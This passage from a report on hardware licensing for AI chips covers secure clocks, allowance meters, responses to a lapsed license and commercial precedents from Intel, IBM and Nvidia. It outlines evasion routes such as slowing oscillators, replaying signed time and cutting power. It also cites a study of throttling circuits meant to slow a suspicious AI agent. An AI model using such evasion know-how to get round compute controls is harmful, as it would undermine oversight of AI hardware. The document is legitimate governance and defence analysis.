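| 1.7 GHz | 6.8 days | 1.0 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^20 |
| 0.85 GHz | 13.6 days | 5.1 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^20 |
| 0.17 GHz | 68 days | 1.0 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^20 |

Real programs do less work than this total because they spend many cycles waiting for data from memory. Memory usually runs on its own clock, so a slower processor spends fewer cycles waiting, and some programs would get a little more done per license, though never more than N × w.

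A slowed clock is therefore nearly harmless if the issuer wants to limit the size of training runs, but it matters more if the aim is to stop all use by a certain date. Once the issuer stops renewing the license, a smuggler could keep a chip running for 68 days instead of about a week, at a tenth of its speed, which may be enough to serve a small model to a few users.

This assumes that the meter counts the same clock cycles that drive the arithmetic units. If an owner can slow the meter's clock while the arithmetic units run at full speed, each metered cycle covers more work and the ceiling no longer holds.

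### Why the chip has no date

A chip keeps time with an oscillator, which produces regular pulses, and a counter, which adds them up. The count gives the time since the chip was switched on. It stops when the power goes off and normally restarts from zero, so a chip that spent six weeks unpowered in a shipping container has no record of those weeks.

An accelerator usually gets the date from its host, the server it is plugged into. The server's owner can set the server's clock to any date. If a license expired on 31 March, the owner could set the clock back to 15 March every morning, and a chip that relied on that clock would run indefinitely.

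Fetching the time over the internet raises other problems. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) notes that the widely used Network Time Protocol lacks essential security features. Its secured version relies on certificates, which are signed files that confirm a server's identity and are valid only between two dates. A device that doesn't know the date can't check whether a certificate is valid, so it can't set up the secure connection it needs to get the date.

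### A clock with its own battery

A battery can keep a clock running while the chip is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting one inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, so that the clock lasts through reboots, shipping and months in storage. They propose layers of batteries because the owner might remove one or let it run down. If someone removed a large outer battery, a small inner one would trigger a protective response, after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. Complete loss of power could trigger the same response as tampering, such as deleting the chip's keys, but this would leave an honest customer whose battery failed with an unusable accelerator.

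Ordinary inaccuracy is a much smaller worry. Quartz oscillators are commonly accurate to about 20 parts per million, so in a day of 86,400 seconds the error is at most

86,400 × 20 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.7 seconds

The clock's ordinary error adds up to about 631 seconds, or 10.5 minutes, over a year. To gain an extra week of use each year, an owner would need to slow the clock by about 1.9 percent, nearly a thousand times the ordinary error. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker might slow a clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. They suggest correcting for temperature and pressure as the clock runs, and responding to abnormal sensor readings. These precautions matter most for simple oscillators built into the chip, which are generally less stable than quartz.

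Losing power causes a much larger clock error than drift does. A clock left without power for one day falls a full day behind, an error that drift at 20 parts per million would take 137 years to produce.

### A counter that never goes backward

A chip without a battery can still store the latest time it has received. If this record can only increase, the chip can reject any earlier date, so the owner can't set it back. O'Gara and colleagues call a component that keeps such a record a monotonic counter. The chip still can't measure how long it was off. In the example of the server set to 15 March every morning, the chip would reject the date on the second morning.

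The counter has to stay accurate even when an attacker chooses when to cut the power. Suppose the chip saves its running total to flash memory once an hour. An owner who cuts the power 59 minutes after each save gets 59 unrecorded minutes every time. O'Gara and colleagues describe two defenses. A capacitor, which stores a little charge, can power one last save as the supply fails, or the chip can round the saved total up at each start. Adding a full hour would remove the attacker's gain, but honest users would lose an average of about half an hour of allowed time per unplanned restart.

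Flash memory also wears out. Saving every hour for five years takes about 43,800 writes, so the chip would probably have to spread them over many memory cells.

### Signed time messages

A chip can also receive the date in a signed message from a trusted server. The signature prevents the owner from changing the date, but not from recording the message in March and playing it back in June. Satellite time signals have a similar weakness. O'Gara and colleagues mention satellite services that authenticate their signals, but suggest a secure clock near the chip may still be needed to guard against replay.

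The remedy is the nonce described earlier. Roughtime, the protocol specified by Ladd and Dansarie, applies it to time:

1. The device generates a random 32-byte nonce and sends it in a request.
2. The server combines many requests into a single short value, so that one signature covers them all.
3. The server signs that value together with its current time and a radius, the margin of error in seconds.
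4. The device checks the signature and confirms that its own request is among those the server signed.

The server can't sign the nonce before the device creates it, so the answer must be newer than the request. Servers without information on leap seconds, the occasional one-second corrections to official time, should set the radius to at least three seconds.

The IETF, which publishes internet standards, approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol in March 2026. *Document Action* (Ira, 2026), a message passing the news to a printing-standards mailing list, described accuracy to within about 10 seconds as good enough for checking certificates. A license that lasts days needs much less accuracy.

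The age of an answer when it reaches the chip depends on the round trip. Call the server's time T, its radius R, and the delay the chip measures between request and answer D. The server signed at some moment during D, so the answer is at most D seconds old, and when it arrives the true time lies between

T − R and T + R + D

If the chip rejects any answer that takes longer than 60 seconds and the radius is three seconds, the true time is at most 63 seconds after T. Roughtime leaves the choice of maximum delay to the device maker.

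At an air-gapped site, a courier might carry the messages by hand. Suppose the request leaves at 9 a.m. on Monday, the server signs the answer at 3 p.m., and an operator loads it at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The chip has measured a delay of 24 hours, so, ignoring the radius, it can place the time between 3 p.m. on Monday and 3 p.m. on Tuesday. If it assumes the earliest time, its clock is 18 hours behind, and the owner could make this worse by holding the answer longer. If it assumes the latest, its clock is six hours ahead, and the customer loses six hours of a dated license. The latest time is the safer assumption because the owner can't gain anything by delaying the answer.

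The chip still can't measure D correctly if someone has slowed its oscillator. If the owner halves the oscillator's speed, the chip measures 12 hours instead of 24 and sets its clock to 3 a.m. on Tuesday, six hours behind. Switching the chip off during the exchange doesn't help the owner if the power loss also erases the nonce, because the chip then has nothing to match the answer against.

After setting its clock, the chip can keep time with its own oscillator again. Ladd and Dansarie multiply the clock's maximum frequency error by the time elapsed and add the result to the uncertainty. An error of 20 parts per million adds about 12 seconds a week.

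A dishonest server could still sign a false date. Under Roughtime, a device should therefore query at least three servers, not all run by the same party, one after another, and then repeat the sequence. The device derives each new nonce partly from the previous answer, which proves the order of the answers. Suppose one server gives noon and the next gives 11:50, each with a radius of three seconds. At least one is wrong, and the device can send both answers to others as proof.

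Using several servers also helps if someone steals a signing key. Roughtime servers sign with temporary keys, each valid for a set period. Ladd and Dansarie warn that even after a key's period ends, a thief can use the key to sign false times that fall within that period. This could let someone make a licensed chip accept an old date as the current one.

Setting a date this way takes an exchange of messages, in which the issuer could instead send a new license for the nonce, as it does for Petrie's security blocks. Separate time messages are useful when the issuer wants to sign dated licenses months ahead and leave timekeeping to others. A license could also specify both an expiry date and an amount of permitted work. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), which proposes letting the public vote on whether an AI agent may keep running, assumes a signed license with a compute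 budget and an expiry. It cites Petrie for the idea, although the licenses in his two designs contain no date.

### Comparing several clocks

Petrie suggests comparing several clocks, which addresses the problem of a slowed oscillator. Two independent oscillators, each accurate to 20 parts per million, should differ by at most 40 parts per million. An alarm set to go off at a difference of 1,000 parts per million would leave plenty of room for ordinary error. An owner who slowed one clock by just less than that would gain about 10 minutes a week.

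Comparing two clocks doesn't reveal a slowdown if both slow together. Chips often derive many of their internal clocks from one reference oscillator on the circuit board, so slowing the reference slows them all in proportion. The second clock therefore needs its own source, preferably one inside the chip. Accelerators also normally change speed to save power or limit heat, and the comparison has to allow for this or it will flag honest customers. Comparing clocks also can't detect a period when the whole chip was off.

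In the firmware design, the chip loses its current license if readings disagree. Without this penalty, an attacker could keep trying until a reading passed.

### Losing the allowance at power-off

In both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses its allowance at power-off, so an owner can't restore an old copy of it. A chip that kept its allowance after power-off would have to update the saved figure constantly as it ran. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, that would take memory that the chip can modify but outsiders cannot. Because these designs erase the allowance, the designer doesn't need to find such memory on a chip already on the market.

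Every restart wastes the unused part of the license. An operator can schedule maintenance for the end of a license and lose almost nothing, but a crash at a random moment wastes half a license on average, or 3.4 days of the 6.8-day sample license. A chip that crashes once a month would waste about 41 days of allowance a year, and the issuer would have to sign about 60 licenses a year for it instead of 54.

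How long the chip stays idle after a crash depends on the design. With the firmware version, the next license may already be in the chip's memory, and work resumes once the chip has checked it. With the security blocks, work can't resume until they receive a reply to their new nonces. If the reply takes a minute, few users will notice. At an air-gapped site where the round trip takes six hours, 12 crashes a year would idle the chip for 72 hours. A training job spread over many chips may have to wait for the slowest one.

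Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. But this helps only while the power stays on. A storm that cuts both the power and the network erases every allowance in the building, and chips that use the security blocks can't restart until someone restores communication or carries the messages by hand.

Counters that only rise could prevent the loss. A chip could store two totals that never fall, all the cycles ever licensed and all the cycles ever used, and calculate the remaining allowance as the difference. Nobody could then restore an old copy of the second total, because the counter cannot be lowered. O'Gara and colleagues propose using such counters, with flash memory and a capacitor, for totals such as the number of operations performed, but existing chips may not have a suitable counter. Fuses could serve as a coarse counter.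 Blowing one fuse per day of running would limit the loss to a day per restart, but would take far more fuses over a chip's life than are likely to be spare.

A chip that kept its allowance would be more convenient for smugglers too, since it would arrive with whatever the previous owner hadn't used.

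## What the chip does when its license lapses

The proposals described so far differ on what an unlicensed chip should do: CNAS and Petrie would stop it completely, while the RAND study would leave it 1 percent of its performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for either a shutdown or a severe slowdown. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip could lose a single capability, such as memory transfers, and keep the rest. The options, from mildest to harshest, are:

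| Response to a lapse | Who is hurt by a mistaken lapse | What an unauthorized holder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Nobody, though an administrator has to look into it | Full use of the chip |
| Reduced speed | Users, who wait longer | A fraction of the speed and all of the memory |
| Loss of fast links to other chips | Customers whose jobs span many chips | Each chip alone, or in a small group |
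| Refusal of new jobs | Customers waiting to start work | Whatever is already running |
| Full halt | Everyone using the chip, until a license arrives | Hardware that a later license or a successful attack could revive |
| Permanent lock | The owner, who must replace the chip | Scrap |

A warning alone wouldn't prevent anyone from using an unlicensed chip, but it could help introduce a licensing scheme. A manufacturer could first release the license check with only a warning and count how often honest customers' licenses lapse by mistake, before any of them lose work. A chip could also start with a warning and move to harsher responses if no license arrived. Nvidia's commercial virtual GPU product already reduces performance in steps when it has no license.

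### Slowing the chip

Lowering the clock speed slows everything a chip does. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study from July 2026, Ma and Forzani looked for controls that slow AI work in particular. They wanted to contain AI systems. If an AI agent behaved suspiciously, circuits beyond its reach would slow it down and give people time to investigate. The throttle works with any trigger inside the protected hardware, so a license meter that reached zero could presumably set it off too.

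The team simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data center GPU, in Accel-Sim, a program that models a GPU cycle by cycle. They ran two matrix multiplications typical of language models. One represented reading a prompt, when the chip processes many words at once, and the other represented producing text, when it generates one word fragment at a time for each user. They then restricted ten features of the memory system, one at a time, cutting capacity or speed to as little as one eighth of normal and raising delays to as much as eight times normal.

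They chose four of these controls for detailed design. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. The cost is in flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit:

| Control at its tightest setting | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost producing text | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer wait for the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
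| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer ports into each core's own memory | 63% | 17% | None |

Reading a prompt uses the same data repeatedly, so a chip with a small cache has to keep fetching it from slower main memory. Producing text involves little arithmetic for each piece of data, so the chip sits idle while it waits for the cache. Ma and Forzani found much the same pattern when they added up the main operations of three complete language models.

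When the controls were tightened in the middle of a prompt-reading calculation, performance settled at its new level after about 5,000 cycles with fewer memory ports and about 80,000 with a smaller cache. At the A100's clock speed of 1.41 GHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.) Either delay is negligible compared with a license that lasts days.

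The four controls slowed six other GPU programs, including scientific and graphics software, much less than the targeted AI work, except for a physics calculation that also depends on the cores' own memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. Selective controls would therefore limit the disruption to an honest customer's other work after a mistaken lapse, but they would also let a smuggler keep using the chip for other work.

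A licensing scheme would need several of these controls at once. If only the cache were reduced, a smuggler could still produce text at 97 percent of normal speed. Most pairs of controls slow the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, because their bottlenecks overlap. Even the strongest of the four left 20 percent of the speed, far more than the RAND study's 1 percent. Ma and Forzani did not simulate training, and they assumed that nobody could alter the chip's circuits, which a smuggler with a laboratory would try to do.

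### How much computation is left

A throttled chip still computes, and a holder with many of them can add their output together. If 10,000 chips run at 10 percent speed, their raw computation equals that of

10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 chips at full speed

The table extends this to a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which US developers once had to report. It uses the earlier hypothetical chip, which performs 10^15 operations a second, and assumes that the chips work together without losses:

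| Speed after the lapse | Equivalent chips at full speed | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 116 days |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 100 | 32 years |

Cutting performance to 10 percent may be enough to discourage smuggling for profit. A buyer would have to pay for, house and power ten smuggled chips to get the computation of one, so a slower chip that is legal to buy may be the better deal. The cut also makes the largest training runs impractical for a holder with 10,000 chips, because training would take three years and the model would probably be obsolete when it was finished.

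The same cut fails to stop smaller jobs. Fine-tuning an existing model (training it a little further for a new purpose) or running it for a few users takes far less computation than training it from scratch. The holder also keeps the memory on all 10,000 chips, so a model too large to fit on 1,000 chips could still run, slowly. A government with 100,000 smuggled chips would have the equivalent of 10,000 left, as many as the holder in the example had before the lapse. If the issuer needs all computing to stop, as in an emergency, even 1 percent may be too much.

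### Smaller clusters and approved programs

Cutting the fast links between chips targets large training runs more directly, since those need thousands of chips working together. Ansari describes an idea, which grew out of a US government request for comment, to limit a chip's communication outside an authorized group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, a model with 10 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes 20 seconds to cross the link. Developers who exchange the whole model at every training step would lose a lot of time.

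Newer training methods require much less frequent communication, and Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. He found no published analysis of what limit would block the most advanced training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing. The restriction also does not affect programs that fit on one chip.

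Refusing only new jobs disrupts honest customers less, because training runs already under way can finish. But a GPU receives its work as a stream of short programs, and the owner's software decides which of them make up a job. A smuggler could open one session before the lapse and feed it work indefinitely. The chip would therefore need a reliable way to recognize a session and a limit on how long one could last.

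*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that accompanies the AI chip and enforces rules on it. When an operating license expired, the chip would fall back to a "baseline ruleset", a short list of computations that its owner may always perform. Chips in a small cluster could run any program, provided the secure processors confirmed that the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger cluster. Larger clusters could run only programs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards.

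The proposal compares this baseline to a bill of rights, because an issuer could not take these uses away by withholding a license. The baseline also reduces the harm from a mistaken lapse. If the authorities signed the most popular models, many chips that only run finished models might never need a license, and mainly developers would apply for one. The proposal leaves small clusters alone on the reasoning that a determined criminal can always find a modest amount of unrestricted computing elsewhere.

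Nobody could reliably change the baseline later. An owner who benefited from a loophole could refuse the update that closed it. If a signed model turned out to be dangerous years after its release, its approval would still stand. The proposal also doesn't specify who would sign. If each state could approve its own programs, any one of them could undermine rules they had agreed on together.

### Halting the chip or locking it for good

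If the chip halts completely, an unauthorized holder cannot compute anything with it, as long as the halting mechanism works. In the firmware design, the chip reports the cause as an error, and an honest customer can fix the problem by loading a valid license.

If only a few of the security blocks that Petrie proposed in 2025 have used up their allowances, the chip keeps computing but produces wrong results, which could look like a hardware defect. Such errors can take a long time to trace. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper mainly by Meta engineers, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which they traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers. The investigations took between several hours and several days. A chip with security blocks should therefore report a low allowance, and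 ideally stop all its work, before the first block runs out.

A permanent lock would make the chip useless even to someone who later obtained a license. The manufacturer could build in fuses that blow when the license lapses. Ansari reports a proposal to use fuses this way when sensors detect that someone is physically breaking into the hardware. A break-in is evidence of an attack, but a missing license may only mean that an email was lost. If every lapse triggered a permanent lock, anyone who could block an honest company's renewals for long enough could destroy its chips, and police could not return recovered chips to their rightful owner in working order. A lease that suspends the chip's key without erasing it avoids both problems.

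### How one lapse stops a training cluster

A company that runs a finished model for the public usually has many copies, so losing one chip stops only the copy that used it. Training is more fragile because developers divide the model and its data among thousands of chips that exchange results at every step, and a step took about 20 seconds on average in the Meta experiments. If one chip stops, the others soon can't continue, and in most large systems all of them must restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.

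Suppose each of 10,000 chips has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a false lapse, and the lapses are independent. The chance that at least one chip lapses on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1 percent

A job that needs every chip would therefore stop about one day in a hundred, even though a single chip would average more than 2,700 years between false lapses.

Ordinary breakdowns are much more common than false lapses. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the average time between failures at 80,000 to 100,000 hours for most GPUs, which makes the daily failure rate 240 to 300 times the assumed rate of false lapses. According to *MoFa* (2025), Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days when it trained Llama 3, a large language model, on 16,384 GPUs. False lapses at one in a million per GPU per day would have added about one more.

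False rejections have to be rare, though. In the simulated radio checks described earlier, the time limit rejected about one honest reply in a thousand. If a job ran on 10,000 chips, each chip took one such check a day, and a single rejection halted the chip, the job would stop about ten times a day. Llama 3's training run had fewer than eight failures a day from all causes, on a larger cluster.

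Each stop also wastes more computing time as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover, partly because the GPUs must reconnect to each other. At 10 minutes per recovery, the job would do useful work for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent of the time, and a single false lapse would waste about 16,700 GPU-hours on the restart alone.

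One remedy is to divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure to 3 minutes, which would raise useful time to 80 percent. Grouping would also limit the damage from an isolated false lapse, but it would not help if all the licenses ran out together, which could easily happen if the issuer signed them on the same day for the same period.

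In a training cluster, a slowed chip can do more harm than a halted one. The other chips wait for it at every step, so one chip at 10 percent speed could slow the whole job to nearly a tenth of its normal pace. The operator will notice a halted chip and can replace it with a spare, but may miss a slow one without looking for it. Meta's engineers built a tool that finds slow GPUs by comparing how long each one spends on shared communication, and it takes less than five seconds to analyze a job on 32,000 GPUs. A smaller operator may have no such tool, so a throttled chip should also report that its license has lapsed.

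### Saving work before a halt

After a restart, the chips must repeat all the work done since the last checkpoint. According to FFTrainer, developers save only occasionally because checkpoints are too large to write within one training step and copying them out of GPU memory disrupts the computation. If a job saved its state once an hour, a stop at a random moment would erase an average of half an hour of work on every chip.

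Unlike most hardware failures, the end of a license is predictable. If the chips report their remaining allowances, the operator's software can watch for the lowest and save the model before it reaches zero. Saving a large model might take several minutes. Keeping the last 15 minutes of a license for this would use

900 seconds × 1.7 billion cycles per second ≈ 1.5 × 10^12 cycles

That is about 0.15 percent of the 10^15 cycles in Petrie's sample license. The operator has to include every chip, because forgetting one chip's allowance is enough to stop the job.

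Some licenses lapse without notice. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes a design in which a chip discards the rest of its license if its usage meters disagree, which would immediately end any job running on it. To keep the job's unsaved work from being lost, designers could halt the arithmetic but let the host computer read the chip's memory for a short time. This would help a smuggler little, since anyone who expects a lapse can save the data beforehand. Such access may be impossible if the license is enforced through security blocks, because some of them control the routes the data would take.

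Giving the developer time to save a partly trained model before the chip halts makes the halt less effective against a dangerous training run. The developer could continue the run on chips without a license check.

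## Commercial hardware that already depends on a license

Intel, IBM and Nvidia have sold computing products that need a license for full use. Intel charged buyers to switch on parts of its server processors. IBM rents out extra capacity inside mainframes that its customers already own, and Nvidia licenses the software that divides one GPU among several users. The companies built these schemes to earn money, so they mainly had to guard against customers who might avoid paying. But the products show how several parts of an operating license work in practice, including signatures tied to one chip, usage meters, renewals and licensing at sites without a network connection.

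### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand let buyers pay to activate circuits that were present but locked in a Xeon server processor. It began with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors in January 2023 and continued with the fifth. At the launch, HPCwire reported that 36 of the 52 new models offered it, at prices from $624 to $10,710 per processor. The ordinary processor cores worked without a license. These were the locked functions, as TechSpot lists them from Intel's documentation:

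| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Quick Assist Technology | Compresses and encrypts data |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Copies and moves data in memory |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Spreads work across processor cores |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database queries |
| Software Guard Extensions | Keeps data in protected memory that other software can't read |
| Virtual RAID on CPU (fifth generation only) | Combines several drives so that data can survive the failure of one |

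Intel offered two ways to pay. Under the activation model, the buyer paid once, either when the processor was made or as a later upgrade. Under the consumption model, the buyer paid for use through a provider such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo or phoenixNAP.

Both relied on license files that the processor itself checked. Intel (2022) published the interface that server software uses to load them, and the Linux operating system has included a driver for it since version 5.18. Loading a license works as follows:

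1. The owner's software writes a key certificate into non-volatile memory on the processor.
2. It then writes the license, which contains the processor's inventory number, a 64-bit license number, the type of license (one-time or metered) and the functions to unlock.
3. The processor uses the key certificate to authenticate the license.
4. If authentication fails too many times, the owner has to restart the machine before trying again. The register that holds this limit has three bits, so the limit is at most seven.

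Intel's license, like the one in Petrie's firmware design, is signed and tied to one chip. But Intel's format has no field for an allowance or an expiry date, so a one-time activation should last as long as the processor.

For metered licenses, the processor keeps a counter that only rises and measures how long the processor has been powered on, normally in seconds, plus a counter for each metered function. At one tick per second, a four-byte counter takes about 136 years to overflow. Software can read the totals, and the processor can sign a digest of them so that a provider can detect altered figures. Intel thus commercialized the kind of signed usage record that O'Gara and colleagues want for AI chips. But the meter only supports billing, and Intel's documents describe no total at which it stops a function.

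Intel also did not design the scheme for frequent renewal. Another three-bit field limits how many licenses or certificates the owner can load between restarts, so an owner who loaded a license every week would have to restart the server at least every seven weeks. The license memory also allows only a limited number of updates, and the processor warns the owner when 50, 75 and 90 percent of them have been used. A license bought once uses few of these updates, but weekly renewals over five years would need about 260.

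### Buyers' reactions and the end of the scheme

Intel presented On Demand as a way for customers to save money. Ronak Singhal, an Intel senior fellow, argued that customers often don't know at purchase whether their software will use the accelerators, so they shouldn't have to pay for them until it does. Analysts interviewed by HPCwire were doubtful. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, suspected that charging users for silicon was a poor strategy. Jim McGregor of Tirias Research liked the idea in theory but expected businesses to need several years to get used to it. He also noted that Intel might have no access to servers on a customer's own premises. AMD, Intel's main rival, charged nothing extra for functions on its chips.

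According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, the main complaint was that the circuits were already inside the processors customers had bought, so the fee looked like paying twice. Intel drew a similar reaction in 2010, when it charged $50 to unlock features of the Pentium G6951 processor.

Few facts about the end of On Demand are documented, and Intel offered little public explanation. Intel archived the On Demand code repository on 10 November 2025, which made it read-only. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel also removed most of the related documents from its website. The Xeon 6 processors that followed do not offer On Demand, according to Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

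The explanations for Intel On Demand's apparent end come from the press. TechRadar states as fact that customers refused to pay for dormant silicon, while Killian calls the scheme's unpopularity only the likely cause. Tom's Hardware infers from the missing software and documents that Intel has abandoned On Demand, and says it is unclear whether the scheme was ever widely adopted. Neither Killian nor Tom's Hardware gives sales figures. Customer resistance is a plausible cause, but a decision to simplify the product range would also explain the missing software and documents.

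Processors with a one-time activation should keep their functions, because the license does not expire. If Intel had used licenses that needed renewal, the functions would have switched off at the first expiry after it withdrew. Killian hopes someone will find a way to unlock the chips once Intel stops supporting the service. Abandoning a licensing scheme can therefore give even honest owners a reason to defeat the lock.

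### IBM's temporary mainframe capacity

IBM builds mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines use to process transactions, and often installs more processors than the customer has bought. The customer activates the spare ones by loading a file, called a record, that changes the machine's licensed configuration while the machine is running. The practice is more than 20 years old. IBM (2004), a draft technical guide, described contracts for temporary capacity on z990 machines, and IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) covers the z17.

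On/Off Capacity on Demand lets customers temporarily double the capacity they have purchased for busy periods, and they pay for each 24 hours of use. A record lasts up to 180 days from the order. At midnight GMT on the expiry date, the machine switches off any extra capacity still in use. Customers can prevent this by ordering a replenishment record, which moves the expiry date, or by turning on automatic renewal. IBM's *System z Capacity on Demand* (2012) lists automatic renewal as new in the generation after the z10.

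Customers can also buy tokens in advance, which work much like an allowance. One token pays for one MSU, IBM's unit of processing capacity, for one day. In an example from the 2012 presentation, a customer who wants 86 extra MSUs for 300 days needs

86 × 300 = 25,800 tokens

Capacity Backup replaces processing power that a customer has lost in an emergency, such as a fire at another data center. The customer can install the record years ahead and activate it when needed. It permits one real activation of up to 90 days, and each year of the contract includes a free 10-day test. A customer who needs longer can load a replenishment record while the emergency capacity is still running. If the record itself expires during use, the capacity stays on for another two days, but the only change the customer can make is to switch all of it off. An issuer of operating licenses could similarly provide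 an emergency reserve that an operator may use once without asking, but a smuggler who obtained the chip would get the reserve too.

Some IBM mainframes have no connection to the company, sometimes because the customer's rules forbid it. For these, IBM lets the customer download a record on another computer and carry it to the mainframe on a USB stick. Automatic renewal doesn't work without a connection, so the customer has to repeat this about twice a year. The contract requires the customer to install each record within 24 hours of downloading it and to send IBM configuration and billing files every month. If the stick is damaged, the customer can download the record again, but the original 24-hour deadline still applies. IBM may charge for a download if the customer doesn't confirm the installation.

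IBM supervises its service for moving capacity between data centers in a similar way. After switching on capacity at the new site, the customer has 24 hours to switch it off at the old one. The machines log every change, and IBM requires customers to send it the logs. This works because a customer such as a bank with a support contract has good reason to send them.

IBM's guides don't give the number of customers who use temporary capacity, but IBM has kept offering it on new machines for two decades, which suggests that enough customers accept it. They also risk less than the owner of a licensed AI chip would, because when a record expires, the mainframe returns to the capacity that the customer bought outright.

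### Nvidia's virtual GPU software

Nvidia's virtual GPU software divides a data center GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that each run their own operating system. Each virtual machine needs a license to keep using its share at full speed. Developers who run AI programs on the GPU without this software don't need a license.

According to Nvidia, the customer buys licenses and assigns them to a license server through an online portal. A virtual machine borrows a license from the server when it starts and returns the license when it no longer needs it. terenceluk (2021), a system administrator's blog, gives a default loan period of one day and a range of 10 minutes to seven days. When the loan ends, the virtual machine has to obtain a new license.

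Administrators face a trade-off when choosing the loan period. The blogger considered shortening the loan to an hour so that a group of virtual desktops would pick up new licenses, but decided against it in case the license server failed. With long loans, however, a virtual machine that loses power without shutting down properly can keep its license for seven days, during which nobody else can use it (Nvidia, 2025).

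A virtual machine that can't get a license loses performance in steps. These are the steps in Nvidia's documentation for version 16 of the software, where CUDA is Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, which most AI programs on its chips use:

| Time since start without a license | Graphics | CUDA programs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames a second | Slower |
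| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames a second | Stop working |

The restrictions end when the virtual machine gets a license, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*. The software counts time from when the virtual machine starts, so a user could apparently stay at full speed by restarting it every 20 minutes, though few people would want to work that way. Under an older edition of Nvidia's *GRID Licensing Guide*, unlicensed virtual GPUs ran at full capability, and Windows users only saw warnings.

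For sites without internet access, the customer can run a license server on its own premises. An administrator downloads a license file from the portal and uploads it to the server. Virtual machines then borrow licenses from the server over the local network. Customers can link up to nine of these servers so that another takes over if one fails. Since version 3.4 of the license system, the file has been valid for three years from the download. Nvidia also supports virtual machines with no network connection, which read a license file stored on the machine itself.

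If Nvidia refused to issue a new file, a server on the customer's premises could keep lending one-day licenses until the old file expired, up to three years later. Nvidia requires administrators to set the server's clock accurately. A paying customer has little reason not to, but a hostile owner might set it back.

### What carries over to AI chips

| | Intel On Demand | IBM temporary capacity | Nvidia virtual GPU software |
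|---|---|---|---|
| One-time or renewed | One-time, or metered for billing | Renewed, up to 180 days at a time for busy periods | Renewed, daily by default |
| What the license controls | Single functions | Processors beyond those purchased | Speed and functions of a virtual GPU |
| Offline use | No further contact needed after a one-time activation | Record carried on a USB stick | Server on the premises, or a file on the virtual machine |
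| Without a valid license | The function stays locked and the cores work | The machine returns to its purchased capacity | Full speed at first, then restrictions in steps |
| What the owner gains by defeating it | Use of an accelerator circuit without the fee | Extra capacity without the daily charge | Software use without the fee |

Intel's processors are the best evidence that a manufacturer can build signed, chip-specific activation into a mass-market product. The IBM and Nvidia schemes show that large organizations can work with expiring authorization, even at disconnected sites, if they have spare time to renew it. The companies' documents don't give the number of licenses in use, so the evidence that these schemes work at scale is the range of products and how long they have been sold.

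Without a license, two of the three schemes still leave the owner with a useful machine, and the virtual GPU remains useful for 24 hours. Even so, Intel's buyers objected to paying for functions they regarded as their own. Buyers would probably object more strongly to an operating license, because they could lose the use of the whole accelerator.

The commercial cases offer much less evidence on resistance to attack. A company that defeated Intel's lock would gain an extra circuit on a processor that already worked and would risk its relationship with its supplier, whereas a smuggler who defeated an operating license would gain the use of the entire chip and could repeat the method on thousands more. Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* explains that its restrictions take effect after the graphics driver loads on a virtual machine that the customer runs, and that for some users Nvidia relies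 on the license agreement instead. Intel's check is inside the processor, so it is the closest of the three to the designs for AI chips. However, paying customers' compliance with it would be little evidence of how long it would withstand a laboratory with physical access to the chip.

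## How a license can stop legitimate users: expired certificates, server failures and attacks

Nobody has publicly reported an AI chip that needs license renewals to keep operating, so there is no record of how often such a scheme stops honest customers. The closest evidence comes from other products that stopped working when an authorization expired. Most of those authorizations were certificates, which are valid only between two dates.

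### Six outages

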